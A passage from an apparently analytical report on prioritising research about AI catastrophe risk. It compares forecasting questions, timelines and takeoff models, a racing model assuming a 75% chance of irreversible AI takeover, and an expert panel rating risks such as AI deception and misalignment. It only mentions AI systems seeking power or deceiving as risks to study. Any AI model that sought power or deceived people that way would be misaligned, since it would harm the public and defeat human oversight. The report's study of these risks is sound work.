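| Interviews | AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Interviews | Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power | 1.59% |
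| Interviews | Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Platforms | Best of the popular questions, about success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others. A difference at least this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of question were equally informative (p = .025). Questions with deadlines from 2050 to 2070 were 11 times as informative on average, but chance could explain that result.

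This is more encouraging for a funder than the two rankings from the adversarial collaboration, because it shows that one side can come up with questions the other finds useful even if they don't agree on a ranking. The experts gave extinction an average probability of 17%, and the superforecasters who rated the questions were relatively sceptical. Yet the superforecasters found questions that came mostly from the experts' worries much more informative than the questions forecasters usually answer.

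Questions about concrete harm from AI seem to be more widely useful than questions about alignment. Experts and superforecasters both valued questions about harm. Experts also found it very informative to ask whether AI capable of most human work had been successfully aligned, but superforecasters cared less about alignment. The adversarial collaboration found much the same difference, and the best question it found for both sides was about a visible demonstration of danger.

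The interview questions were compared with popular questions from forecasting platforms, which were fairly easy to beat. People are drawn to popular questions because the events are interesting, and nobody had chosen these for what they revealed about extinction. Only 7% of them were about harm from AI, compared with 20% of the interview questions. The three superforecasters interviewed may also have contributed some of the questions that the sceptical raters liked. And because the scores are averages over eight people, one strong reaction could raise a question's score a lot, which is less likely with the medians used in the earlier study. The nine-fold difference is therefore reasonable evidence that interviews can uncover useful questions, but weak evidence about which ones sceptics would put first.

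The interviews were also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models to generate or filter them. They also suggest going back to the forecasters as the answers become known in 2030 to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

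## Models of AI timelines and takeoff

Questions about timelines and takeoff speed came fairly low on the lists of both the sceptics and the concerned group. Several researchers have built detailed models of these subjects, and the equations make it easier to see which inputs a forecast depends on. The models calculate when AI will automate AI research, how fast it will improve after that, or whether the improvement will sustain itself, but none estimates the chance of a catastrophe. They can therefore rank uncertainties only within timelines and takeoff, which excludes alignment difficulty. The 75% chance of catastrophe that Gan borrowed came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the group's timelines model doesn't calculate it.

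### Davidson's compute gap

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, modelled takeoff as the crossing of a gap. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into the largest training run, adjusted for better software:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The three quantities multiply, so their growth rates add. Davidson estimated how much effective compute developers would need before AI could do 20% of tasks, and how much before it could do all of them. The gap is the ratio of the second amount to the first. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gap of 10,000 takes four years to cross and a gap of 100 takes two. The full calculation is more complicated because AI takes over more of the research along the way, which shortens the remaining time.

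With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the date was very sensitive to growth rates. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website that accompanies the report, includes an analysis of which parameters matter most. But Epoch AI, which programmed the model and runs the website, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis", so we shouldn't rely on it to rank the parameters.

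### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

A more recent model has a much clearer ranking of uncertainties. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing hardware and human staff.

Earlier models usually treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

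An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Meanwhile, each new idea is harder to find than the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if both of these ratios are above 1:

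efficiency returns = e ÷ r

capability returns = (h × s × k) ÷ ((1 − σ) × r)

The table explains the symbols. Growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tracks it with a set of mostly software tasks.

| Input | Central value | Range | First-order Sobol index |
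|---|---|---|---|
| e: efficiency progress | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| r: growth in research inputs, mainly staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| k: how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| σ: how easily more of one task makes up for less of another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| s: software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| h: time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

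At the central values, efficiency returns are 1.07, so each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. Capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

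Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of efficiency progress with the other inputs.

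### Why time-horizon growth scores zero

If AI's time horizon stopped growing, capability would stall and Tadepalli's model could never produce an explosion. But learning the exact growth rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty, partly because METR has already measured it fairly precisely. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Growth could also slow well beyond that range without the capability condition failing. With the other inputs at their central values, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 15 months. By contrast, the efficiency condition would fail if efficiency progress fell from 0.92 to 0.86, and the range for efficiency progress extends down to 0.42.

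Faster growth in the time horizon wouldn't change much either. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, so even an unlimited time horizon could raise the share of explosions from 49% to at most 56%.

Two other inputs, k and σ, have low first-order indices although their ranges are wide. With all other inputs at their central values, capability returns stay above 1.3 if either k or σ is at its lowest value, but not if both are. First-order indices leave out this combined effect because they measure each input separately.

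The ranking also changes if we use this model to estimate how large capability returns are, instead of whether an explosion happens. With Tadepalli's ranges and a logarithmic scale, σ would account for about half of the variance in capability returns and k for about 30%. Efficiency progress would account for none, because it isn't in the formula for those returns.

Efficiency progress probably deserves to rank first in this model among the uncertainties about whether an explosion happens. Tadepalli combined four estimates of it (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The first comes from the falling price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance, and it gets half the weight because it is closest to the quantity the theory uses. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing. Tadepalli set the width of the range by averaging the sources' margins of error,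 which leaves out how much the sources disagree. If 0.09 were right, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and an explosion could not happen. Including that possibility would probably put efficiency progress even further ahead.

A bigger problem for the ranking is that the model only includes computing power for running AI researchers. Developers also need computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli calls this need one of the biggest potential bottlenecks to an explosion. The ranking can't include it because it isn't an input to the model.

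### How a bend in the curve moves the date

Tadepalli's lowest-ranked input is closely related to the most important input in the AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025. This model has 33 parameters and forecasts both dates and takeoff speed. It first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Finally, it estimates how fast AI improves once people no longer contribute.

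Two of the modellers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also reviewed Carlsmith's argument. They enter their own numbers into the model and then adjust the results for what they think it leaves out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's inputs gave a median date of 2029 for the automated coder, adjusted to 2030. Lifland's gave late 2030, adjusted to mid-2032. Lifland's inputs also gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year.

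The modellers estimate when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace human coders. They prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less progress than the one before, to an exponential trend, which doubles at regular intervals. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

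A simplified example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take people eight hours, and that replacing coders requires tasks of about 130 working years, close to Lifland's requirement. That is 15 doublings. Suppose the first takes 5.5 months:

| Each doubling takes | First 3 doublings | All 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 15 months | 3.6 years |
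| The same time | 16.5 months | 6.9 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 18 months | 14.6 years |

The fastest and slowest curves are only about three months apart after three doublings, which would be hard to detect in noisy data, but they are 11 years apart by the end. Requiring a shorter task length narrows the gap somewhat. If tasks of three working years were enough, the exponential curve would reach that length in about 4.4 years and the curve with shortening intervals in about 2.9.

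Better measurements may come slowly because long tasks are expensive to test. METR's set has 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but Tadepalli notes that only five of those times come from people who completed the task. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the model with its builders and listed the inputs it is most sensitive to. According to Kwa, the predicted date of the automated coder depends most on the bend in the curve, the present doubling time and the time horizon that coders' jobs require. The predicted time from then to superintelligence depends most on how much research taste AI gains with each doubling of effective compute.

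The bend can also appear to affect takeoff. When a reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* changed the setting from each doubling being 10% easier than the last to all doublings being equally hard, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over 4. One of the modellers then delayed the automated coder to nearly the same date by changing the present doubling time instead, and got nearly the same takeoff. This is probably because computing power grows more slowly in later years, so almost anything that delays the automated coder also slows takeoff.

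### The criticism and the modellers' reply

Kwa also thought the model was far too sensitive to the bend. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Kwa reported that changing this one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate the parameter well.

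Another reader thought the arguments for a superexponential curve were generally correct but should influence the date less. The argument that time horizons must become infinite concerns how they relate to effective compute. It might show only that a given AI system will score a longer time horizon than we expected, not that the system is any better at replacing coders. One of the modellers replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI system can replace coders. This is reasonable if we know how long the horizon must be, but the modellers disagree about that. Kokotajlo agreed with a critic that 125 years was "complete overkill" and used a lower number.

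With Kokotajlo's other inputs, switching to an exponential curve delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the recent doubling time of about four months continued, even an exponential curve would reach the automated coder in 2030. The curve's shape is therefore important in Kokotajlo's version too, but its effect on the date can be smaller than 21 years.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the same milestone and moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a further update that summer, the group conceded that its use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because people disagree strongly about the bend and nobody knows which time horizon is long enough. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers), and its modellers now give uplift the most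 weight.

The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. We can change one input at a time:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until the automated coder |
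|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present speed-up is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Present speed-up is 4, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Required speed-up is 32 instead of 20 | 25 |

The top-ranked question is now how much AI speeds up programmers today. Experiments can answer that more directly than they can show how a trend will bend years from now, though the method still assumes that the speed-up keeps growing exponentially. The modellers expect it to grow faster than that, as they do for time horizons, but think the difference matters much less here. Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, thinks it plausible that problems with AI systems' alignment and reasoning will hold back the speed-up.

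Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing inputs for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had produced the dates.

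### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons. If S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, software improves at this rate:

rate of improvement = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 90% of tasks gives each remaining task ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The share of tasks automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

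In Kwa's model, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Kwa varied each input in turn while drawing the others at random. The inputs that delayed the date most were the parameter β and the factor by which effective compute must grow to go from automating 50% of tasks to automating 73%, which Kwa put at between about 4.5 and 67. The other inputs had modest effects. The relative importance of labour and computing power matters little because both are growing quickly.

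Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of 2034. Kwa therefore thinks any reasonable model will predict that AIs will be better researchers than people before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But the ranges are educated guesses, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work. Wider ranges for the other inputs could change both the ranking and Kwa's conclusion.

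### The rankings side by side

| Model | Output | Headline result | Most important input | Less important inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Date of AGI and length of takeoff | AGI in 2040, with original settings | Size of the compute gap and speed of crossing it, judging by the model's structure | No reliable ranking |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Date of automated coder | 2029 (Kokotajlo) or late 2030 (Lifland) | Bend in the time-horizon curve | Present doubling time and required time horizon come next |
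| The same model | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 26% chance of under a year (Lifland) | Gain in research taste per doubling of effective compute | Several inputs, including the value of top researchers' taste, come next |
| AI Futures Project, simple uplift model | Date of automated coder | 21 months from summer 2026 (Kokotajlo) | Present speed-up | Speed-up required |
| METR | Date of 99% automation of AI research | 2032 | β, and the compute needed for more automation | Relative importance of labour and computing power |
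| Tadepalli | Whether a software intelligence explosion happens | 49% of draws | Efficiency progress | Time-horizon growth |

The biggest apparent conflict is over time horizons, which determine the date in the AI Futures Model but contribute nothing to the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Most of this conflict disappears once we compare the models' outputs, because someone could be sure that AI will eventually do very long tasks and still have no idea whether that will take three years or fifteen. The inputs differ too, since Tadepalli varies the present growth rate, which METR has measured, while the AI Futures Model also varies how that rate will change.

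Models with different outputs can also agree on which uncertainties matter most. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties behind timelines, and Tadepalli wants better data on efficiency progress more than anything else. These are largely the same question, because algorithmic progress lets AI do the same work with less computing power. Kwa's β is closely related, since it sets how much research each further improvement takes. A funder interested in both the date and the chance of an explosion could reasonably pay to measure algorithmic progress first. However, the agreement isn't fully independent, because both models use the same standard equation from economics for how ideas get harder to find, as does the AI Futures Model.

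### Disagreement about the same output

The METR and AI Futures models both put their milestones around the early 2030s, although automating 99% of research isn't quite the same as replacing coders. The inputs that most affect those dates differ because Kwa deliberately removed the bend, which dominated the larger AI Futures model, from the METR model. The data didn't require that choice, and a funder who saw only Kwa's list of top inputs wouldn't know that the bend had been a candidate.

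The models disagree on whether a software intelligence explosion happens. We can apply Tadepalli's test to Kwa's equations by fixing human labour and computing power. Kwa assumes that AI labour is never scarce on the tasks AI can do, so the efficiency condition drops out, leaving a version of the capability condition. Progress accelerates if α is larger than β multiplied by a number that measures how slowly automation responds to effective compute. In Kwa's ranges, that number is at least 1.5 and β is at least 0.3, so α would have to exceed 0.45, but its highest value is 0.35.

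Because of a deliberately conservative choice, Kwa's model produces no explosions, while Tadepalli's produces them in 49% of draws. The inputs to Kwa's model can't be ranked by importance, because varying any of them within its range doesn't change the result. The bottleneck also differs, with efficiency the tighter constraint in 80% of Tadepalli's draws and capability the only constraint in Kwa's model.

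Davidson and Houlden (2025) make a third choice in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by starting after AI has automated AI research, so they need no capability condition. Their central estimate of returns to software research is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is close to Tadepalli's efficiency returns. Without the capability condition, 56% of Tadepalli's draws would have produced an explosion instead of 49%.

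The AI Futures modellers instead ask whether better research taste alone could cause an explosion, in which each doubling of research speed comes faster than the last. With Lifland's inputs, it does in 38% of simulations. The result depends on how quickly AI gains taste, how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than typical ones, and how fast ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's model counts superhuman taste only as an efficiency gain, so it can't show whether taste is the most important uncertainty. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters.

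Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree, even though they use the same model. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that their forecasts for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything hadn't moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters agreed this was somewhat concerning.

Evidence could bring Lifland and Kokotajlo closer together on the most important input for takeoff, which is how fast AI gains research taste. Early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo's stayed at 3, so the gap between them shrank by about a fifth.

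## One racing model run at two levels of risk

In Gan's racing model, the ranking by size of two reasons why AI labs go too fast depends on the level of danger. Gan ran the same equations with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and again with a 25% chance, and the ranking reversed. The takeoff models can't be used to test for such a change because they leave out the danger.

### How the race works

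At full speed, each lab in the model spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so capability rises slowly for about a year and then very fast. The danger in any month, if no catastrophe has happened yet, is:

monthly hazard = (danger of using the current AI + danger per step of progress × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

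Both kinds of danger grow with capability. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would otherwise be. With Gan's numbers, the knowledge a lab gains by slowing down reduces risk more than the extra months of exposure increase it.

Three racing labs each choose how much computing power to move from serving customers to capability research. One of them will win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Gan calls this competition the contest. The model also includes a hazard externality, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three own, but a lab that speeds up considers only its own loss.

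Gan compares the race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. The rule removes both forces, because no lab can get ahead and the joint payoff includes the danger to all three labs. That payoff still excludes harm to everyone else.

### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% comes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. In it, hypothetical independent risk assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months and to carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, they would put the chance at about 40%. The group chose these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

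Gan treats 75% as the top of a range. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave the 25% estimate in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan considers it a cautious lower figure, since the model assumes a full-speed takeoff.

### The larger cause changes

A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces total hazard enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25% a month, which only compensates the labs for getting their money later.

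| Forces at work | Hurdle at 75% risk | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle at 25% risk | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 1.7% | 50% | 25% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% | 0.75% | 5.2% | 10% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 8% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% | 0.25% | 0.72% | 4% |

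Gan reports most of these figures, and the 0.6% hurdle and the risks of 10% and 8% follow from the rest.

At 75%, racing is 69 percentage points more dangerous than the common rule. Removing the contest closes 91% of that gap if it is removed first, and 39% if the hazard externality is removed before it. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest and 35% to the externality. At 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it goes first and 20% if it goes second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause, at 56%.

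The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. The chance of winning the prize adds 2.5 points to the hurdle of a lab that counts all the danger its research creates. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs each month of delay to remove three times as much, so the same prize adds 7.5 points. Removing the contest first therefore lowers the hurdle by 7.5 points, but removing it after the lab starts counting all the danger lowers it by only 2.5. Averaging over the two orders divides this joint effect between the forces, as Shapley effects do for correlated inputs.

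A government that could remove only one force wouldn't need the average to choose which one. At 75% it should remove the contest, which would leave a 12% risk instead of 33%. At 25% it should remove the externality, though the difference is only about two points.

### Why a threefold change is enough

When the risk falls threefold, from 75% to 25%, the sum of the monthly hazards falls nearly fivefold, from 1.39 to 0.29. The danger that a month of delay removes falls by about as much as the hazard.

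Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research at both levels of risk, and sets the strength of the contest to explain that choice. When delay removes less danger, a weaker contest is enough to explain it, so the contest's part of the hurdle drops from 7.5 points to about 1. The other parts, 0.25 points for discounting and 0.5 for the externality, stay the same because they depend on the interest rate and the number of labs.

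Removing the externality divides the racing hurdle by three at either level of risk, so research falls to 3.1% both times. Removing the contest always leaves a hurdle of 0.75%, which is a small fraction of the 8.3% racing hurdle at the higher risk but nearly half of the 1.7% hurdle at the lower risk. The two causes tie when the racing hurdle is 2.25%, three times 0.75%. We calculate from Gan's figures that this happens at a full-speed risk of about 31%. The ranking would therefore stay the same if that risk fell from 75% to 35%, but would reverse if it fell to 25%.

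Unlike in a model that multiplies independent factors, the level of risk doesn't cancel out here, because the loss from waiting stays fixed while the danger changes. The threshold in a yes-or-no funding decision is fixed in the same way.

This is hard to read as the effect of danger alone, because making the contest weaker at 25% also changes what the model implies about the market. A lab with a year's lead would have only about a 36% chance of winning the prize, barely better than a third, so anyone who accepts the 25% results must also believe that arriving first hardly matters.

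By our rough calculation, if the contest stayed as strong as it was at 75% and only the hazard fell, the labs would put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. Removing the externality alone wouldn't slow them down, and the contest would remain the larger cause, with an average share of about 87%. Similarly, in one of Gan's checks, doubling the productivity of safety research with the contest held fixed lowers the full-speed risk to 32%, but removing the contest first still closes 91% of the gap.

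The ranking of the causes therefore changes as the danger falls if we hold the labs' speed fixed, because the model must then assume weaker competition. If we instead hold fixed how much customers reward the leader, the ranking stays the same. The choice depends on which of the two we are confident about, but neither is measured well, and Gan's 50% is an assumption.

### From causes to research questions

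Gan ranks causes of racing, while a funder wants to rank research questions. Studying a large cause further would teach us little if it is already well understood. Gan varies the inputs one at a time, which shows how much the results depend on each. At 75%, for example, making the contest half as decisive lowers the racing risk to 49%, while making it twice as decisive raises the risk only to 81%. Of all the changes Gan tried, only cutting the full-speed risk to 25% brings the contest's average share below half. But most of the values are illustrative, so these checks don't show which input people are least sure about, which a funder would also need to know.

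The reason for the reordering does apply to research questions. Two advisers could accept every equation in this model, agree on how fast labs are moving, and still disagree about what to study. One would want to know how much the market rewards whoever finishes first, and the other how to hold labs responsible for harm to others. A funder who wants to know whether the advisers' research priorities will match should look for quantities, such as the cost of delay, that stay the same when the risk changes.

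### A slower takeoff

Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months has little effect on the ranking. The contest's average share rises from 65% to 69% if Gan refits the contest's strength, and to 66% if the strength stays fixed. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength can explain a 50% research share. With the original strength, labs instead race at the 95% limit, and the contest's average share is still about two thirds.

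*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to two countries that agree to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up sooner and the other has less time to respond. Eventually the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The slower takeoff barely changes when this happens, which is after 19.1 months instead of 18.9 in the main example. But it raises the chance of catastrophe that remains when both countries respect a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 10.3%.

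How long an agreement can last depends much more on the level of danger than on the length of the takeoff. The main example uses milder risks than the takeoff model's own. With risks based on the 75% scenario, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so deadly that a country wouldn't do it even after catching the other cheating, so the threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. At 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and the countries almost immediately stop being willing to pay for monitoring.

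### Doubt about safety research

Rankings can also change while the risk at full speed stays the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for slowing AI development under ten assumptions about safety research, each of which gives a 75% risk if development runs at full speed. The table shows three of the ten assumptions. Each figure is how many percentage points a rule takes off the risk, and a negative figure means the rule raises it.

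| Rule | Original assumptions | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research speeds up as computing power grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| More safety research, paid for by customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
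| Cap on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Only older AI systems may do AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

Every rule delays development by up to a year except the one paid for by customers, which causes no delay. The cap on monthly risk slows development mostly near the end, when the AI is most dangerous. It moves from fifth place to first if safety researchers learn a lot in the extra months, and to last if they learn little, because people are then exposed to dangerous systems for longer. The two rules at the top of the original list move computing power into safety research early, and they help under all ten assumptions.

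Adding a foreign rival to the model can also reverse the advice. In Gan's work on agreements, the cap lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older AI systems lowers it to 68%. But if a rival six months behind keeps racing, the cap raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule raises it to 87%, because the rival catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

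### Conclusions that survive lower risk

Gan comes closest to naming a top research question when asking what a regulator can guarantee. Suppose the regulator wants to guarantee both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. If the productivity of safety research might be below 0.57 times Gan's central value, no policy can guarantee both. If the regulator can rule out anything below 0.69 times that value, it can guarantee both by requiring a year of safety research alone, then a repeat of the original development path with all spare computing power going to safety. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out anything below Gan's central value, a different policy would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

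Gan therefore recommends measuring how much safety research reduces the danger and how well its findings carry over to stronger AI. The limits of 0.57 and 0.69 are the same whether the full-speed risk is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%, so advisers whose estimates differ by a factor of 15 could agree that this measurement determines what the regulator can promise. However, Gan tightens the cap in proportion as the risk falls. With a fixed cap, an adviser who estimates a low risk would think the promise much easier to keep and might see less need for the research. Gan also treats the other inputs as known, so the analysis does not test whether uncertainty about them matters more.

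The level of risk also does not affect who should give up computing power for extra safety research in Gan's (2026) *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if they will receive more than 63.5% of all computing power once the takeoff ends. Otherwise, taking at least some of it from capability research sacrifices less. This threshold is the same at 75% and 25% risk. Both options reduce the same danger, so a lower risk shrinks their benefits in the same proportion and does not change which one sacrifices less.

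## Expert panels and a joint statement without a common model

A funder can get a ranking without a formal model by asking a large group of experts to score each item on a list of risks or research areas, then averaging the scores. The experts can use different models or none at all. Two recent panels worked this way. In another case, two groups of authors with opposing forecasts wrote a joint statement of what they agree on.

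### A panel's ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

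For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The ranking uses the mean level. These five risks came top, assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures:

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, hack or design weapons, whether people misuse it or it fails | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
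| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People use AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | AI misleads people without anyone intending it | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

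### How firm the order is

First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so the order within the top five means very little. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more and give a different order, with competitive dynamics falling from joint first to fourth. Even so, all five intervals share values such as 17.5%.

Risks with overlapping intervals can still differ. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 percentage points, by our rough calculation about two and a half times the difference that the choice of raters would typically produce, so it is probably real. The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons could easily be chance.

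The mean level is also an odd measure of severity, because a risk that is equally likely to do substantial harm (3) or severe harm (4) scores 3.5, the same as one with a 62.5% chance of catastrophe and a 37.5% chance of negligible harm. This matters for misalignment, which isn't among the top five by mean severity even though the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for false information.

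The order changes again if governments and companies make what the study calls pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm then tie at 12%, while competitive dynamics drops to 7%. Environmental harm had 34 raters, the fewest of any risk.

The study's experts also saw all 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% of the experts chose them, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choices. Power centralisation and dangerous capabilities were again in the top five, but competitive dynamics and false information were not. Overreliance on AI, 20th by severity, came eighth.

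Three risks (weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation) are therefore near the top on every version of the list, but they overlap. According to the study, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Harm from a misaligned system can also count as dangerous capabilities, which may have lowered misalignment's rank. Competitive dynamics is a cause of other risks on the list, and one expert revised their scores for it after reading others' comments, reasoning that races could lead to many of the worst outcomes.

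### Whether worried and unworried experts agree

The experts largely agreed about typical harm but disagreed about the chance of catastrophe. They differed most on misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare (harm to AI systems themselves), for which there is little historical evidence. If everyone who claimed expertise in a top-five risk rated it, the interval widths imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. That is larger than the averages, so a mean of 21% must combine some answers near zero with others that are much higher.

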